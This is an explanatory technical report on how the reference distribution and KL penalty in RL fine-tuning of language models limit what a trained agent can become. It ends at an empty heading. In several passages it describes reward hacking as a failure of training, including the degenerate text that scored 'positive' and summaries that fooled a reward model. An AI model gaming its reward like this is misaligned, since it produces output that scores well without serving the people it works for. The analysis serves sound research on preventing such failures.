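# How the choice of anchor distribution limits what a fine-tuned agent can become

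## What an anchor is and how it enters training

Fine-tuning by reinforcement learning adjusts a model that already behaves sensibly so that it earns a higher score over many rounds of trial and scoring. It changes the model's policy, which gives a probability for each possible action or, in a language model, each possible response. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score when the policy drifts away from a second, fixed distribution, which papers mostly call the reference policy and this report calls the anchor. An anchor can be a model of how people behave, a raw pretrained model, a model that has already learned to follow instructions, or an older copy of the agent itself. The anchor determines which changes in behaviour are penalised more heavily, so the choice of anchor may limit what the finished agent can do.

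### Training without an anchor

A training run without the penalty shows what the penalty is for. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes a language model trained to continue book excerpts by 24 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The reward, the number that training tries to raise, came from a classifier trained on Amazon reviews to tell positive from negative text. With no penalty, the model ended up continuing unrelated excerpts with the same string, which included the words "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The classifier rated this output 99.97% likely to be positive.

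Part of the trouble is that the classifier had learned from real reviews, so its scores for gibberish were meaningless. A better reward model would help with that, but *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes a second problem that remains even with a perfect reward model. Expected reward is highest when the policy puts all its probability on the single best-scoring text, so maximising reward alone pushes a policy that produces varied text towards producing the same text every time.

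The decline can also be gradual. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts under penalties of different strengths and asked people to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. Further optimisation made them worse while the reward model's scores stayed high, and eventually those scores became negatively correlated with human preference. One over-optimised model summarised a post about a broken fridge with a line beginning "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair", followed by stock phrases that it also added to summaries of posts about gymnastics and roommates.

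### The penalised objective

The standard remedy is to maximise

expected reward − β × KL(agent, anchor)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the agent's distribution has moved from the anchor's. For each option, take the logarithm of the agent's probability divided by the anchor's, then average these logarithms, weighting each by how often the agent picks that option. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The coefficient β is the price, in reward, of one nat.

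Suppose there are three possible responses, and training has moved the agent towards the third:

| Response | Anchor | Agent | log(agent/anchor) | Weighted by agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.916 | −0.183 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.693 | −0.139 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.792 | 1.075 |
| Total | | | | 0.753 |

The divergence is about 0.75 nats. If C earns a reward of 1 and the others earn nothing, the move raises expected reward by 0.5, from 0.1 to 0.6. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.075, much less than the gain. At β = 1 the penalty is 0.75, which exceeds the gain, so the agent would do better to stay at the anchor or move less. If only the anchor changes, so that it gives C a probability of 0.001 and B a probability of 0.499, the same agent's divergence rises to 3.47 nats, and the penalty at any given β is more than four times as large.

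KL divergence also depends on direction, and averaging over the anchor's choices instead of the agent's gives 0.56 nats for the distributions in the table. Most fine-tuning averages over the agent's choices, which is known as reverse KL. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes reverse KL as encouraging the agent to concentrate where the anchor has high probability, and forward KL as encouraging it to cover everything the anchor does. An agent under reverse KL can therefore drop many of the anchor's habits with little penalty, but is penalised more heavily for taking up a behaviour the anchor almost never shows.

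Developers often think in terms of a total allowance for divergence from the anchor, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes much research on the method as a question of how to spend this "KL budget". Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different divergences, so in some experiments they set a target divergence and used a controller that adjusted β by at most 2% per step to stay near it. They also used the anchor to define part of the task. Their labellers judged only style, and the penalty was meant to keep the text coherent and on topic.

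### Tokens and whole responses

A language model writes one token at a time, and the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The log-ratio between agent and anchor for a whole response is therefore the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens, so small differences accumulate. An agent that diverges from the anchor by an average of 0.01 nats per token, which a reader would hardly notice at any one word, has diverged by 10 nats after 1,000 tokens. Its typical response is then about 22,000 times more likely under the agent than under the anchor. Ziegler and colleagues also allowed 10 nats in their sentiment task, but their continuations had only 24 tokens, so their agent could diverge by roughly 0.4 nats per token, forty times as much as in the first example.

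The reward usually arrives once, at the end of the response, while the penalty is spread across the tokens, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. Some methods add up the token penalties and others average them. *Beyond Pairs* (2026), a method for learning from rankings of several responses, divides by the response's length. So does GRPO, a popular algorithm for training reasoning models that scores several responses to one prompt against each other. With averaging, the penalty for the 1,000-token response above is 0.01 nats instead of 10, and β would have to be a thousand times larger to have the same effect, so a value of β is hard to interpret without knowing which convention the method uses.

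The code may also depart from the formula in less visible ways. Zhang and colleagues show that GRPO estimates its penalty on text sampled from a slightly older policy without reweighting to correct for this, so its updates do not generally follow the intended objective. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) proves that penalising each next-token choice can target a different final policy from penalising whole responses. The two targets are the same only when the rescaling constants along a response add up to the same total for every response.

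### Where anchors come from

Developers build a model of human behaviour through behaviour cloning. They record people playing a game or operating a robot, then train a policy to predict what the person did next. This method is mostly used in games and robotics. *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Tirumala, Galashov and colleagues, 2020) cites StarCraft agents that drew on expert human demonstrations as a successful use of this kind of prior knowledge.

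A base model has been trained only to predict the next token, typically over trillions of tokens of text. It can continue a document but has not been trained to answer requests. It is the natural anchor when reinforcement learning directly follows pretraining. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, cite DeepSeek-R1 as the case that showed that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains on checkable answers, could get long reasoning from a base model without supervised reasoning examples.

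An instructed model, often called an SFT (supervised fine-tuning) model, is a base model trained further on demonstrations of good answers. It is the usual anchor in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the reward comes from a model of human preferences. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, the SFT model encodes fluency, instruction-following and a prior over reasonable responses. It also picks up its demonstrators' incidental habits.

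An earlier checkpoint is a saved copy of the agent from the same training run, so it takes no extra work to obtain. Zhang centres the penalty on whichever copy collected the data, so no separate reference model is needed. Other methods periodically replace the anchor with a recent copy, which is called a reference reset. In one summarisation experiment in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), reference resets did better than steadily weakening the penalty towards a fixed anchor. Tirumala and colleagues note that a moving anchor limits how far the policy moves in each round but does not necessarily constrain where it ends up. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) therefore uses two separate penalties, one towards the current policy to keep updates stable and one towards a fixed reference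 to preserve prior knowledge and discourage exploitation of the reward model.

The anchor can also be the uniform distribution, which gives every option the same probability. Penalising divergence from it rewards the agent for randomness, and practitioners call this an entropy bonus. Ziegler and colleagues tried an entropy bonus in place of the usual penalty in their sentiment task, and the output was more varied but still gibberish. The comparison is rough because the strengths of the two penalties were not matched, but it suggests that the usual penalty kept the text readable because its anchor gave higher probability to well-formed English, not because it encouraged randomness.

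### Direct preference optimisation

Some methods use an anchor without any reinforcement learning loop. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, the data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the one people preferred. Ordinary RLHF would first fit a reward model to these pairs. DPO skips that step by using the known formula for the best policy under the penalised objective, which lets the policy's log-ratio to the anchor stand in for the reward. For a preferred response w and a rejected response l, the loss is

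−log σ( β log[agent(w)/anchor(w)] − β log[agent(l)/anchor(l)] )

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training lowers the loss by making w more likely and l less likely, both relative to the anchor. Suppose β is 0.1 and the agent has doubled the anchor's probability for w and halved it for l. The formula then treats the agent as predicting the human choice with a probability of only 53%, so the loss keeps pushing. With a larger β the same shift would count for more and the push would fade sooner. The penalty never appears as a separate term, yet β and the anchor still govern how far the agent travels.

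### History of the penalty

Tirumala and colleagues trace the objective to work in control theory by Todorov in 2007 and by Kappen and colleagues in 2012. Natasha Jaques and colleagues brought it to sequence models in 2017, with rewards based on music theory, and to dialogue in 2019. They called it "conservative fine-tuning" and "KL-control", according to Korbak and colleagues. *RLHF Deciphered*, a 2024 critical review of RLHF, credits the 2019 paper with proposing a copy of the initial model as the reference.

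Between 2019 and 2022, the typical anchor in this line of work changed from a pretrained language model to a model that already behaved like an assistant. In 2019, Ziegler's team applied the penalty with pretrained language models as anchors. A year later, Stiennon and colleagues used an anchor that had first been trained on human-written summaries. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) described InstructGPT, which extended the method to general requests. About 40 contractors supplied the demonstrations and comparisons. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on about 13,000 training prompts produced the anchor, and the penalty applied at every token. The final version also mixed in updates on the original pretraining data, because the penalised model's scores on standard language benchmarks had dropped. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's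 answers to those of the unmodified GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons.

### One model in three roles

In most of these runs, the anchor model has three roles. It supplies the agent's initial weights. It is also the first source of exploration, because the agent learns only from sampled responses and is identical to the anchor at the start. Finally, it is the reference point from which the penalty measures how far the agent has moved. Ziegler and colleagues used one language model for all three roles and also initialised the reward model from it. In the standard DPO recipe, the SFT model generates the response pairs, provides the starting weights and serves as the reference model in the loss.

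When a trained agent lacks some ability, the penalty is only one possible cause. Suppose a base model solves a certain mathematics problem once in 100,000 attempts, and training samples 160 attempts at it in total. Unless the model improves at the problem in the meantime, the chance of seeing even one success is about 0.16%. Without a success, training has nothing to reinforce, even with β set to zero.

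One of Ziegler's summarisation results shows how hard it is to separate the initial model's role as a starting point from its role in the penalty. Reinforcement learning from the pretrained model produced summaries that copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. Starting from a supervised summariser cut those figures to 6% and 30%. The initial model had a large effect, but the gap is not evidence about the penalty in particular, because a new starting model also changes what the agent first samples.

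A model can supply the initial weights, generate the sampled responses or serve as the centre of the penalty without doing all three. Wang and colleagues compare two versions of a simple method that trains only on correct responses. One version samples from the fixed SFT model and the other from the current policy, which lets it explore beyond the SFT model and keep improving later in training. In *Beyond Pairs* the weight of the penalty falls to zero by the end of the run, after which the starting model can shape the result only through the initial weights and the sampled responses. When a public preference dataset comes without the SFT model that generated it, Rafailov and colleagues train a substitute anchor on the preferred responses, so the centre of the penalty is a different model from the one that generated the responses.

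Pass@k, a measure of exploration, is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, it succeeds at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a model with p = 1% does so within 100 attempts about 63% of the time. Pass@1 measures reliability, while pass@k at large k comes closer to measuring coverage, or how readily sampling produces a correct response. Models with the same pass@1 can differ widely in pass@k. For example, a model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% at any k, while a model that solves every problem half the time scores 50% at k = 1 but nearly 100% at k = 100. Training that turned the second model into the first would leave pass@1 unchanged, but the model would lose the ability to solve half the problems.

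## What the mathematics says an anchored agent can and cannot reach

For any anchor, any bounded reward and any β above zero, exactly one policy maximises the penalised objective, and a short formula describes it. Because the formula gives the result of perfect training, comparing it with real runs helps to separate limits that come from the anchor and β from limits that arise because a run stopped early or never sampled a good response.

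### The best policy under the penalty

To find the best policy, take the anchor's probability for each response y, multiply it by exp(reward(y)/β), and divide by the total Z so that the probabilities sum to 1:

best(y) = anchor(y) × exp(reward(y)/β) / Z

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. Write out the KL divergence between an arbitrary policy q and this candidate, using the definition of KL, and rearrange the terms. The result is

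objective(q) = β log Z − β KL(q, best)

The term β log Z does not depend on q. KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match, so the objective reaches its maximum only when q equals the candidate. Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, with the anchor as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence.

In the earlier example, responses A, B and C have anchor probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and only C earns a reward of 1. At β = 1, the best policy gives them probabilities of 0.43, 0.34 and 0.23. At β = 0.1, it gives C more than 99.9%. In both cases A and B keep their original ratio of 5 to 4 because they earn the same reward.

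If the anchor gives a response a probability of exactly zero, the best policy does too, however large the reward. For all other responses Z cancels out of the ratio between any two:

best(y₁)/best(y₂) = anchor(y₁)/anchor(y₂) × exp((reward(y₁) − reward(y₂))/β)

The anchor therefore sets the starting odds, and the reward gap divided by β determines how much training should multiply them. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) points out that even a small reward gap can change the odds enormously. At β = 0.001, which the paper describes as a common setting, a gap of 0.1 multiplies them by more than 10⁴³.

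### How small β has to be

Suppose a desired behaviour earns a reward of 1, everything else earns 0, and three hypothetical anchors produce the behaviour once in a thousand, a million or a billion responses. If an anchor produces the behaviour with probability p, the fine-tuned agent produces it half the time when β equals 1/log((1 − p)/p), and more often when β is smaller.

| Anchor's probability | β at even odds | Best policy at β = 0.1 | Best policy at β = 0.05 |
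|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 0.145 | 0.957 | over 0.999 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.072 | 0.022 | 0.998 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.048 | 0.00002 | 0.33 |

The threshold falls slowly as p falls, because it depends on the logarithm of p. An anchor that shows the behaviour a million times less often requires a β only about three times smaller. At a fixed β, however, the same difference can determine whether the behaviour dominates or almost never appears. At β = 0.1, an agent trained from the first anchor shows the behaviour 96% of the time, while one trained from the third shows it about twice in 100,000 responses.

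The thresholds also scale with the reward gap. If the desired behaviour scores only 0.01 more than the alternatives, which can happen with a learned reward model, β has to be a hundred times smaller in each row.

Dymetman argues that developers should choose a target success rate instead of a β, because the same β means different things with different anchors. To reach 90% correct answers, β should be 0.23 if the anchor is right 10% of the time and 0.45 if it is right half the time. If the anchor is already right 90% of the time, any finite β pushes the best policy above that rate. An experiment that swaps anchors while holding β fixed therefore also changes the success rate that training aims for.

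At β = 0.001 the formula excludes very little. With a reward gap of 1, a behaviour needs a probability of only about 10⁻⁴³⁴ under the anchor to reach even odds, far less than the probability of most specific answers a person could name. If a model trained with such a weak penalty on whole responses fails to acquire some rare skill, the penalty for divergence from the anchor is unlikely to be the reason.

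### What a fixed budget can buy

Some developers cap the total divergence instead of penalising it. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) gives the best policy under a hard cap, which has the same exponential form as the best policy under a penalty, with a multiplier in place of β. A cap and a penalty therefore select from the same family of policies. The cap also implies a simple bound on how common a behaviour can become.

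Sort all responses into those that show the behaviour and those that do not. Let p be the anchor's total probability for the behaviour and q the agent's. Merging responses into groups hides any differences inside the groups, so it can only lower the KL divergence. What remains is the divergence between two weighted coins:

KL(agent, anchor) ≥ q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The argument uses only the definition of KL, so the bound holds for every training algorithm and model architecture. The bound is an equality when the agent keeps the anchor's relative odds within each group. The best policy does this when the reward depends only on whether the behaviour occurs.

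An agent that always shows the behaviour has q = 1, so the right-hand side becomes −log p, which is 6.9 nats for the one-in-a-thousand behaviour, 13.8 for one in a million and 20.7 for one in a billion. With a budget of 10 nats, the agent can always show the first behaviour, but it can show the second at most about 76% of the time and the third about 52%.

The agent reaches these ceilings only if it uses the whole 10-nat budget on the behaviour. Changes in tone, length or formatting draw on the same budget. If they use 8 nats, the ceilings for the two rarer behaviours fall to about 18% and 11%. An average drift of 0.008 nats per token would use that much in a 1,000-token response.

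The bound applies to each prompt separately, while training logs often show an average over prompts. An agent that diverges from its anchor by 10 nats on average could diverge by 100 nats on one prompt in ten and not at all on the rest. If developers replace the anchor partway through training, the bound then applies relative to the new anchor.

An older form of the limit relates the average reward to the square root of the divergence. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves that such a bound holds when the reward has sub-Gaussian tails under the anchor, meaning that extreme rewards are about as rare as in a bell curve, or rarer. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) states a similar limit for rewards between 0 and 1, where the gain cannot exceed the square root of half the divergence. At half a nat, this allows a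 gain of 0.5, while the grouping argument allows only about 0.05 for the one-in-a-million behaviour. The square-root bound is more useful for graded rewards, where improvement comes from many small changes. Korbak and colleagues cite RLHF experiments in which average reward rose roughly in line with the square root of KL.

### Non-zero probability and the cost of search

Language models choose tokens with a softmax, which exponentiates a score for every possible token and rescales the results into probabilities. An exponential is never zero, so a language-model anchor gives every finite string some probability, though it may be too small for the string ever to appear in practice. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) correctly proves that if the anchor gives every action some probability, the best policy does as well. It concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse,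 the narrowing of a model's output to one or a few kinds of response. That conclusion is too strong, because the theorem still allows the policy to give a response a probability of 10⁻³⁰, so low that no one would ever see the response.

To have an even chance of seeing a one-in-a-billion behaviour once, and so of having anything to reinforce, a developer would need to draw about 693 million responses from the anchor. A cleverer algorithm might look in better places, and Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, ask how much that can help. They prove that, in their setting, the number of responses a learner has to sample is at least on the order of the smaller of two quantities:

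min( coverage coefficient, exp(R_max/β) )

The coverage coefficient is the largest ratio of any response's probability under the best policy to its probability under the anchor. It is roughly the number of draws from the anchor needed to get a high-reward response by chance. The coefficient is at most exp(R_max/β), where R_max is the largest possible reward. When β is large, the best policy stays near the anchor, so training has little to add to what the anchor already does.

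For the one-in-a-billion behaviour, the best policy at β = 0.1 is still so close to the anchor that the coverage coefficient is only about 22,000. At β = 0.04 the best policy shows the behaviour almost every time, and the coefficient is nearly a billion. Weakening the penalty makes the best policy show the behaviour more often, but it doesn't make the behaviour easier to find. The formal theorem is somewhat weaker than the summary above, because it halves the exponent in exp(R_max/β).

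The proof uses a single prompt with one hidden response that earns a high reward. The learner may sample from any policy it can represent, not just the anchor. But the policies likely to produce the hidden response occupy only a tiny region of the parameter space, and the learner does not know where it is. It can search the space blindly, which takes a number of attempts exponential in the number of dimensions, or it can keep sampling from the anchor until the response appears.

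Several assumptions carry this result:

- Every policy is the anchor's distribution multiplied by the exponential of a linear function of fixed features. This is similar to training only the last layer of a network.
- The learner obtains responses only by sampling, and learns a response's features only after drawing it.
- The number of features is large compared with 1/β. The simplified bound needs at least 1/β³ of them.
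- The learner asks for scores on fewer than an eighth of all possible responses.

It is also a worst-case bound, meaning that no algorithm of this kind can be fast on every such problem. Many real problems may be easier, for instance because practice on simple tasks raises the odds of solving harder ones. The framework also doesn't cover the case where a developer writes out the missing solution and trains the agent on it.

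The bound need not apply to the amount of scored data. Foster and colleagues count the responses a learner samples separately from those it submits for a reward. An earlier algorithm, XPO, needs a number of scores that grows with the square of the number of features and does not depend on coverage, but nobody knows how to run it efficiently. Their own algorithm, SpannerSampling, draws many responses from the anchor, but in its first phase it requests scores only for pairs whose features differ enough from those already scored. Coverage still affects how many responses it must sample, but not how many it must score. This matters when each score requires a laboratory test or an expert's time. The online version of DPO scores every response it draws, so poor coverage increases both the sampling and the scoring it needs.

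Foster and colleagues also describe a way to reduce the number of samples needed. If a token-by-token policy can represent the best policy, and the learner can return to a partial response and try different continuations, then the anchor needs to cover individual tokens rather than whole responses. Suppose a solution needs 20 unusual tokens, each with a probability of 10%. The anchor would write the whole sequence once in 10²⁰ attempts, but each token is only ten times less likely than it should be. However, the learner has to estimate how promising a partial response is, and the proof assumes that a linear function of known features can do this.

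### Reverse KL, forward KL and support constraints

Developers could replace the usual reverse KL with forward KL or a pure support constraint. A support constraint lets the agent redistribute probability freely among responses whose probability under the anchor exceeds some threshold, and forbids all other responses. The three options treat the same change in behaviour very differently. In the table, a "mode" is a cluster of similar responses.

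| Change | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Support constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop a bad mode that has half of the anchor's probability | 0.69 nats | Infinite | Free |
| Shift two equal modes to 90% and 10% | 0.37 nats | 0.51 nats | Free |
| Raise a behaviour from 10⁻⁶ to 90% | 12.1 nats | 2.3 nats | Free above the threshold, otherwise forbidden |
| Give 5% to something the anchor never does | Infinite | 0.05 nats | Forbidden |

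*CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, proves that if a model keeps only one of several non-overlapping modes and reproduces it exactly, its reverse KL divergence is minus the logarithm of that mode's weight. The penalty does not depend directly on the lost modes, so losing a useful one adds no more to it than losing a harmful one of the same size. *MaD-RL* (2026) notes that forward KL becomes infinite when the agent abandons something the other distribution still does, while reverse KL becomes infinite when the agent does something to which the other distribution gives no probability. A forward KL penalty therefore discourages the agent from abandoning the anchor's flaws as well as its skills.

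Perhaps more surprisingly, forward KL penalises rare behaviours very little. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the best success rate under each penalty when every response simply passes or fails. At β = 0.1, the best rates for the three hypothetical anchors are 96%, 2% and 0.002% under reverse KL, but about 90% for all three under forward KL. The forward penalty depends on how much the agent has reduced the probability of the anchor's usual behaviour, and hardly at all on how unusual the replacement is. For rare behaviours, the best success rate under this penalty is close to 1 − β, with the remaining responses left as they were. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the best policy under a forward penalty can even place probability outside the anchor's support if the reward is higher there. But the agent still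 has to find the behaviour, and the search problem is the same under either penalty.

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) measures this difference in a simulation. The anchor is a bell curve, and the agent puts 5% of its probability in a new mode six units away. A small drift already puts both forward and reverse KL at 0.04, and adding the new mode raises forward KL to 0.09 and reverse KL to 0.75. Moving the mode further away leaves forward KL flat, while reverse KL grows with the square of the distance. Reverse KL is therefore much better at flagging an exploit that is very unlikely under the anchor, but it penalises an equally unlikely useful discovery just as heavily.

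Distance matters in this example because a bell curve has tails, so the anchor gives nearby actions more probability than distant ones. How far the agent can move depends on the width of the curve. *When Do Gaussian Priors Fail?* (2026) works out the best policy for an anchor made of several bell curves, with a reward that falls with the squared distance from a target. Each curve's centre moves part of the way to the target, by the fraction

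σ² / (σ² + β/2λ)

where σ is the curve's width and λ is the weight on the reward. With β = 2 and λ = 1, a curve of width 1 moves halfway. A curve of width 0.1 moves 1% of the way.

An anchor whose distribution is too narrow can therefore block small corrections. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) tested this by narrowing an anchor's distribution while keeping its average action fixed at one good enough for 60% of the best possible performance. As the width approached zero, the divergence and the training gradients exploded, learning became unstable and returns fell. A support constraint with a hard edge would also forbid any step past that edge, however small. Some robotics methods avoid the problem by penalising the distance between actions instead of a ratio of probabilities.

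### Why the penalty does not preserve diversity by itself

When all correct answers earn the same reward, the best policy keeps the anchor's relative odds among them. If the anchor uses one valid method fifteen times as often as another, so does the best policy. GX-Chen and colleagues stress that changing the penalty strength, β, does not alter this ratio. Without a penalty, every policy that is always correct earns the same reward, even one that always gives the same answer. Dymetman shows that as β approaches zero, the penalised optimum approaches what he calls the filtered model, which is the anchor with its wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled. In theory, then, even a very weak penalty preserves the diversity of the anchor's correct answers.

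GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model, to output either 1 or 2 in a set format, with a reward of 1 for either number. Across several random seeds and several values of β from 0.001 upwards, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing a single answer, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. The formula instead predicts a mixture of the two answers, unless the base model's preference was extreme to begin with.

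Agents collapse partly because the penalty for it is tiny. If an anchor splits its correct answers evenly between two options, an agent that drops one of them adds log 2, or 0.69 nats, to its divergence. At β = 0.01, the penalty is equivalent to losing 0.007 in reward. Gaining even one percentage point of accuracy by collapsing outweighs that, and random variation in the sampled rewards can easily obscure such a small incentive to keep both options.

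Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, identify a force that pushes the other way. In an idealised model of training without a penalty, the log-ratio between the probabilities of two outcomes i and j changes at the rate

pᵢ × advantageᵢ − pⱼ × advantageⱼ

where an outcome's advantage is its reward minus the current average reward. Suppose that two correct answers have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1 and everything else is wrong. The average reward is 0.3, so both have an advantage of 0.7, but the commoner answer receives twice the push. Its lead grows, which increases the push further. The process slows as errors disappear and the advantages shrink, but nothing in the reward reverses it.

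Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable under this objective, which is true of their model without a KL penalty. Adding the penalty changes the objective, and exact training would then converge to the best policy, with the anchor's odds intact. They describe the KL term as opposing the pressure to collapse and say developers therefore have to tune it carefully. They propose instead dividing each reward by how often the current policy produces that outcome, which removes the advantage of common outcomes.

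A model may also be unable to represent the best policy. Dymetman illustrates this with sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, which count as correct if the first token matches the last. The anchor produces a correct sequence about 35% of the time. The agent chooses each token based only on the one before it, so its last token cannot depend directly on the first, and it cannot represent the filtered model. Training puts 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222 at β = 0.2, and 97% on 000 alone at β = 0.1. This agent can easily produce correct sequences by repeating the previous token, and when β is small the gain in accuracy outweighs any loss of variety.

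The same restricted agent could have matched the filtered model much more closely. But one of the closer policies Dymetman computed was right only about 39% of the time, so gaining that variety would have meant much lower accuracy. The example is deliberately tiny, and Dymetman presents the wider conclusion as a qualitative prediction. Large language models can represent far more than this agent can, although some models of the same general type provably cannot filter exactly.

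d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, tested the penalty directly on tasks where a program can tell which of several valid solutions a model has found. They trained a version of Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters, using a range of β values. Stronger penalties preserved more variety among the correct answers but lowered pass@8. The penalty also could not add variety that the anchor lacked. For comparison, the researchers stored one verified example of each solution found during training and rehearsed all of them equally often. Across the three kinds of task they could compare, this gave higher pass@8 on average than a KL penalty that preserved the same amount of variety. In two of the three, coding and a task about planning with a limited pantry, the anchor was already varied enough for the KL penalty to do better.

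When rewards differ, β determines which solution is more likely under the best policy. GX-Chen and colleagues give an example with two good regions. One has a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of about −4.05 under the anchor, and the other has a reward of 1.0 and a log-probability of about −5.95. The best policy makes the two equally likely at β = 0.25/1.9, or about 0.13. Above that value it puts more probability on the region that is likelier under the anchor, and below it on the region with the higher reward, so only a narrow range of β gives both regions substantial probability.

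Researchers disagree about whether switching to forward KL solves the problem. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports that models trained with reverse KL, or with no KL term, declined in pass@k and forgot earlier skills, while models trained with forward KL kept several styles of solution. GX-Chen and colleagues found that an ordinary forward KL penalty could also produce too little variety, and they prove that optimising an objective with such a penalty is not the same as minimising forward KL to some fixed target. The two results may be compatible, because *The Choice of Divergence* describes its forward penalty as, in effect, an "anchor dataset" that the model keeps rehearsing. Rehearsal shows the agent solutions it no longer samples, which simply reversing the KL formula may not do.

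GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward instead. Their method, MARA, adds a bonus to the reward for each response above a quality threshold. The bonuses exactly offset the differences in the anchor's probabilities for these responses, so the best policy gives them all equal probability. In many of the "1 or 2" runs, the policy trained with MARA still produced both numbers. In a test with chat prompts, the average number of distinct answers was 3.96 with standard GRPO, 4.14 with MARA using reverse KL, and 4.62 with MARA using forward KL. The standard errors were about 0.25, so only the forward-KL result looks like a clear improvement.

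### Penalising changes among correct answers only

The usual penalty discourages some changes that developers want. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization* splits forward KL into three parts, which measure changes in the share of correct answers, the mix of correct answers, and the mix of wrong answers. When the anchor is often wrong, the penalty on the share of correct answers works against the reward, and the penalty on the mix of wrong answers preserves mistakes for no benefit.

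The paper's remedy, correctness-conditioned KL (CoKL), penalises only changes in the mix of correct answers. The agent can become right more often without penalty if its correct answers keep the same proportions as the anchor's. The paper proves that the best policy under CoKL is always correct and keeps those proportions exactly, whereas the best policy under ordinary forward or reverse KL still makes some mistakes. If the anchor is right 30% of the time and β is 0.1, the best policy is wrong about 7% of the time under forward KL but only about 0.01% of the time under reverse KL. Under reverse KL, the error rate becomes serious mainly when β is large or the anchor is almost never right.

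The best policy under CoKL also uses valid methods in the same proportions as the anchor, but the penalty for adopting a rare method is small. If a new correct method came to supply half of the agent's correct answers, the penalty would be about 0.69 nats, however rare the method had been under the anchor.

The researchers tested CoKL on three Qwen3 models, training them first on mathematics and then on general chat. They rescaled the mathematics scores so that 100 is the level before chat training and 0 is the level after chat training with no penalty. For chat, 0 is the level before chat training and 100 is the level after it with no penalty. A negative mathematics score means that the model forgot more than it did with no penalty.

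| Penalty during chat training | 0.6B: maths / chat | 1.7B: maths / chat | 4B: maths / chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 68 / 85 | 26 / 102 | −340 / 78 |
| Forward KL | 71 / 93 | 73 / 98 | 45 / 102 |
| Forward KL, correct answers only | 74 / 95 | 73 / 98 | 43 / 104 |
| CoKL | 72 / 101 | 75 / 101 | 46 / 104 |

CoKL had the best average at every size, but it beat the better of the other two forward penalties by only 1.4 to 2.4 points. The gap between the forward penalties and reverse KL was far larger for the two bigger models. Restricting reverse KL to correct answers did not close this gap, and on the 1.7B model this variant retained a mathematics score of only 5 points.

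A further test suggests that most of CoKL's benefit comes from rehearsing correct answers written by the anchor. The training loss has one term for this rehearsal and another that corrects for the agent's own success rate. Removing the correction lowered the 1.7B model's mathematics score only from 75 to 73, while removing the rehearsal lowered it to 4.

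## When the anchor is a learned copy of human behaviour

To keep an agent close to human behaviour, developers train a model on records of what people did and use it as the anchor. They cannot use people directly because calculating the penalty requires a probability for every action the agent takes. The penalty therefore limits how far the agent moves from the model, which may be wrong about people, especially in situations the records do not cover.

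### Why closeness to the model may not mean closeness to people

Training the model makes KL(people, model) small, and the penalty keeps KL(agent, model) small. Developers care about KL(agent, people), which can be large even when the other two are tiny. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves this with a two-outcome example.

Suppose people never take a certain action, the model gives it a probability of 0.5%, and the agent copies the model exactly. The divergence from people to the model is about 0.005 nats, and the divergence from the agent to the model is zero. But the divergence from the agent to people is infinite, because the agent sometimes does something that people never do. An agent that always took the action would be only 5.3 nats from the model.

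Predictive training averages its errors over what people do. It therefore penalises a model heavily for missing a common human action, but barely for leaving a little probability on actions that people never take. Ordinary sampling rarely produces these actions, but reinforcement learning can make them common if they earn more reward.

### A theorem about unprecedented situations

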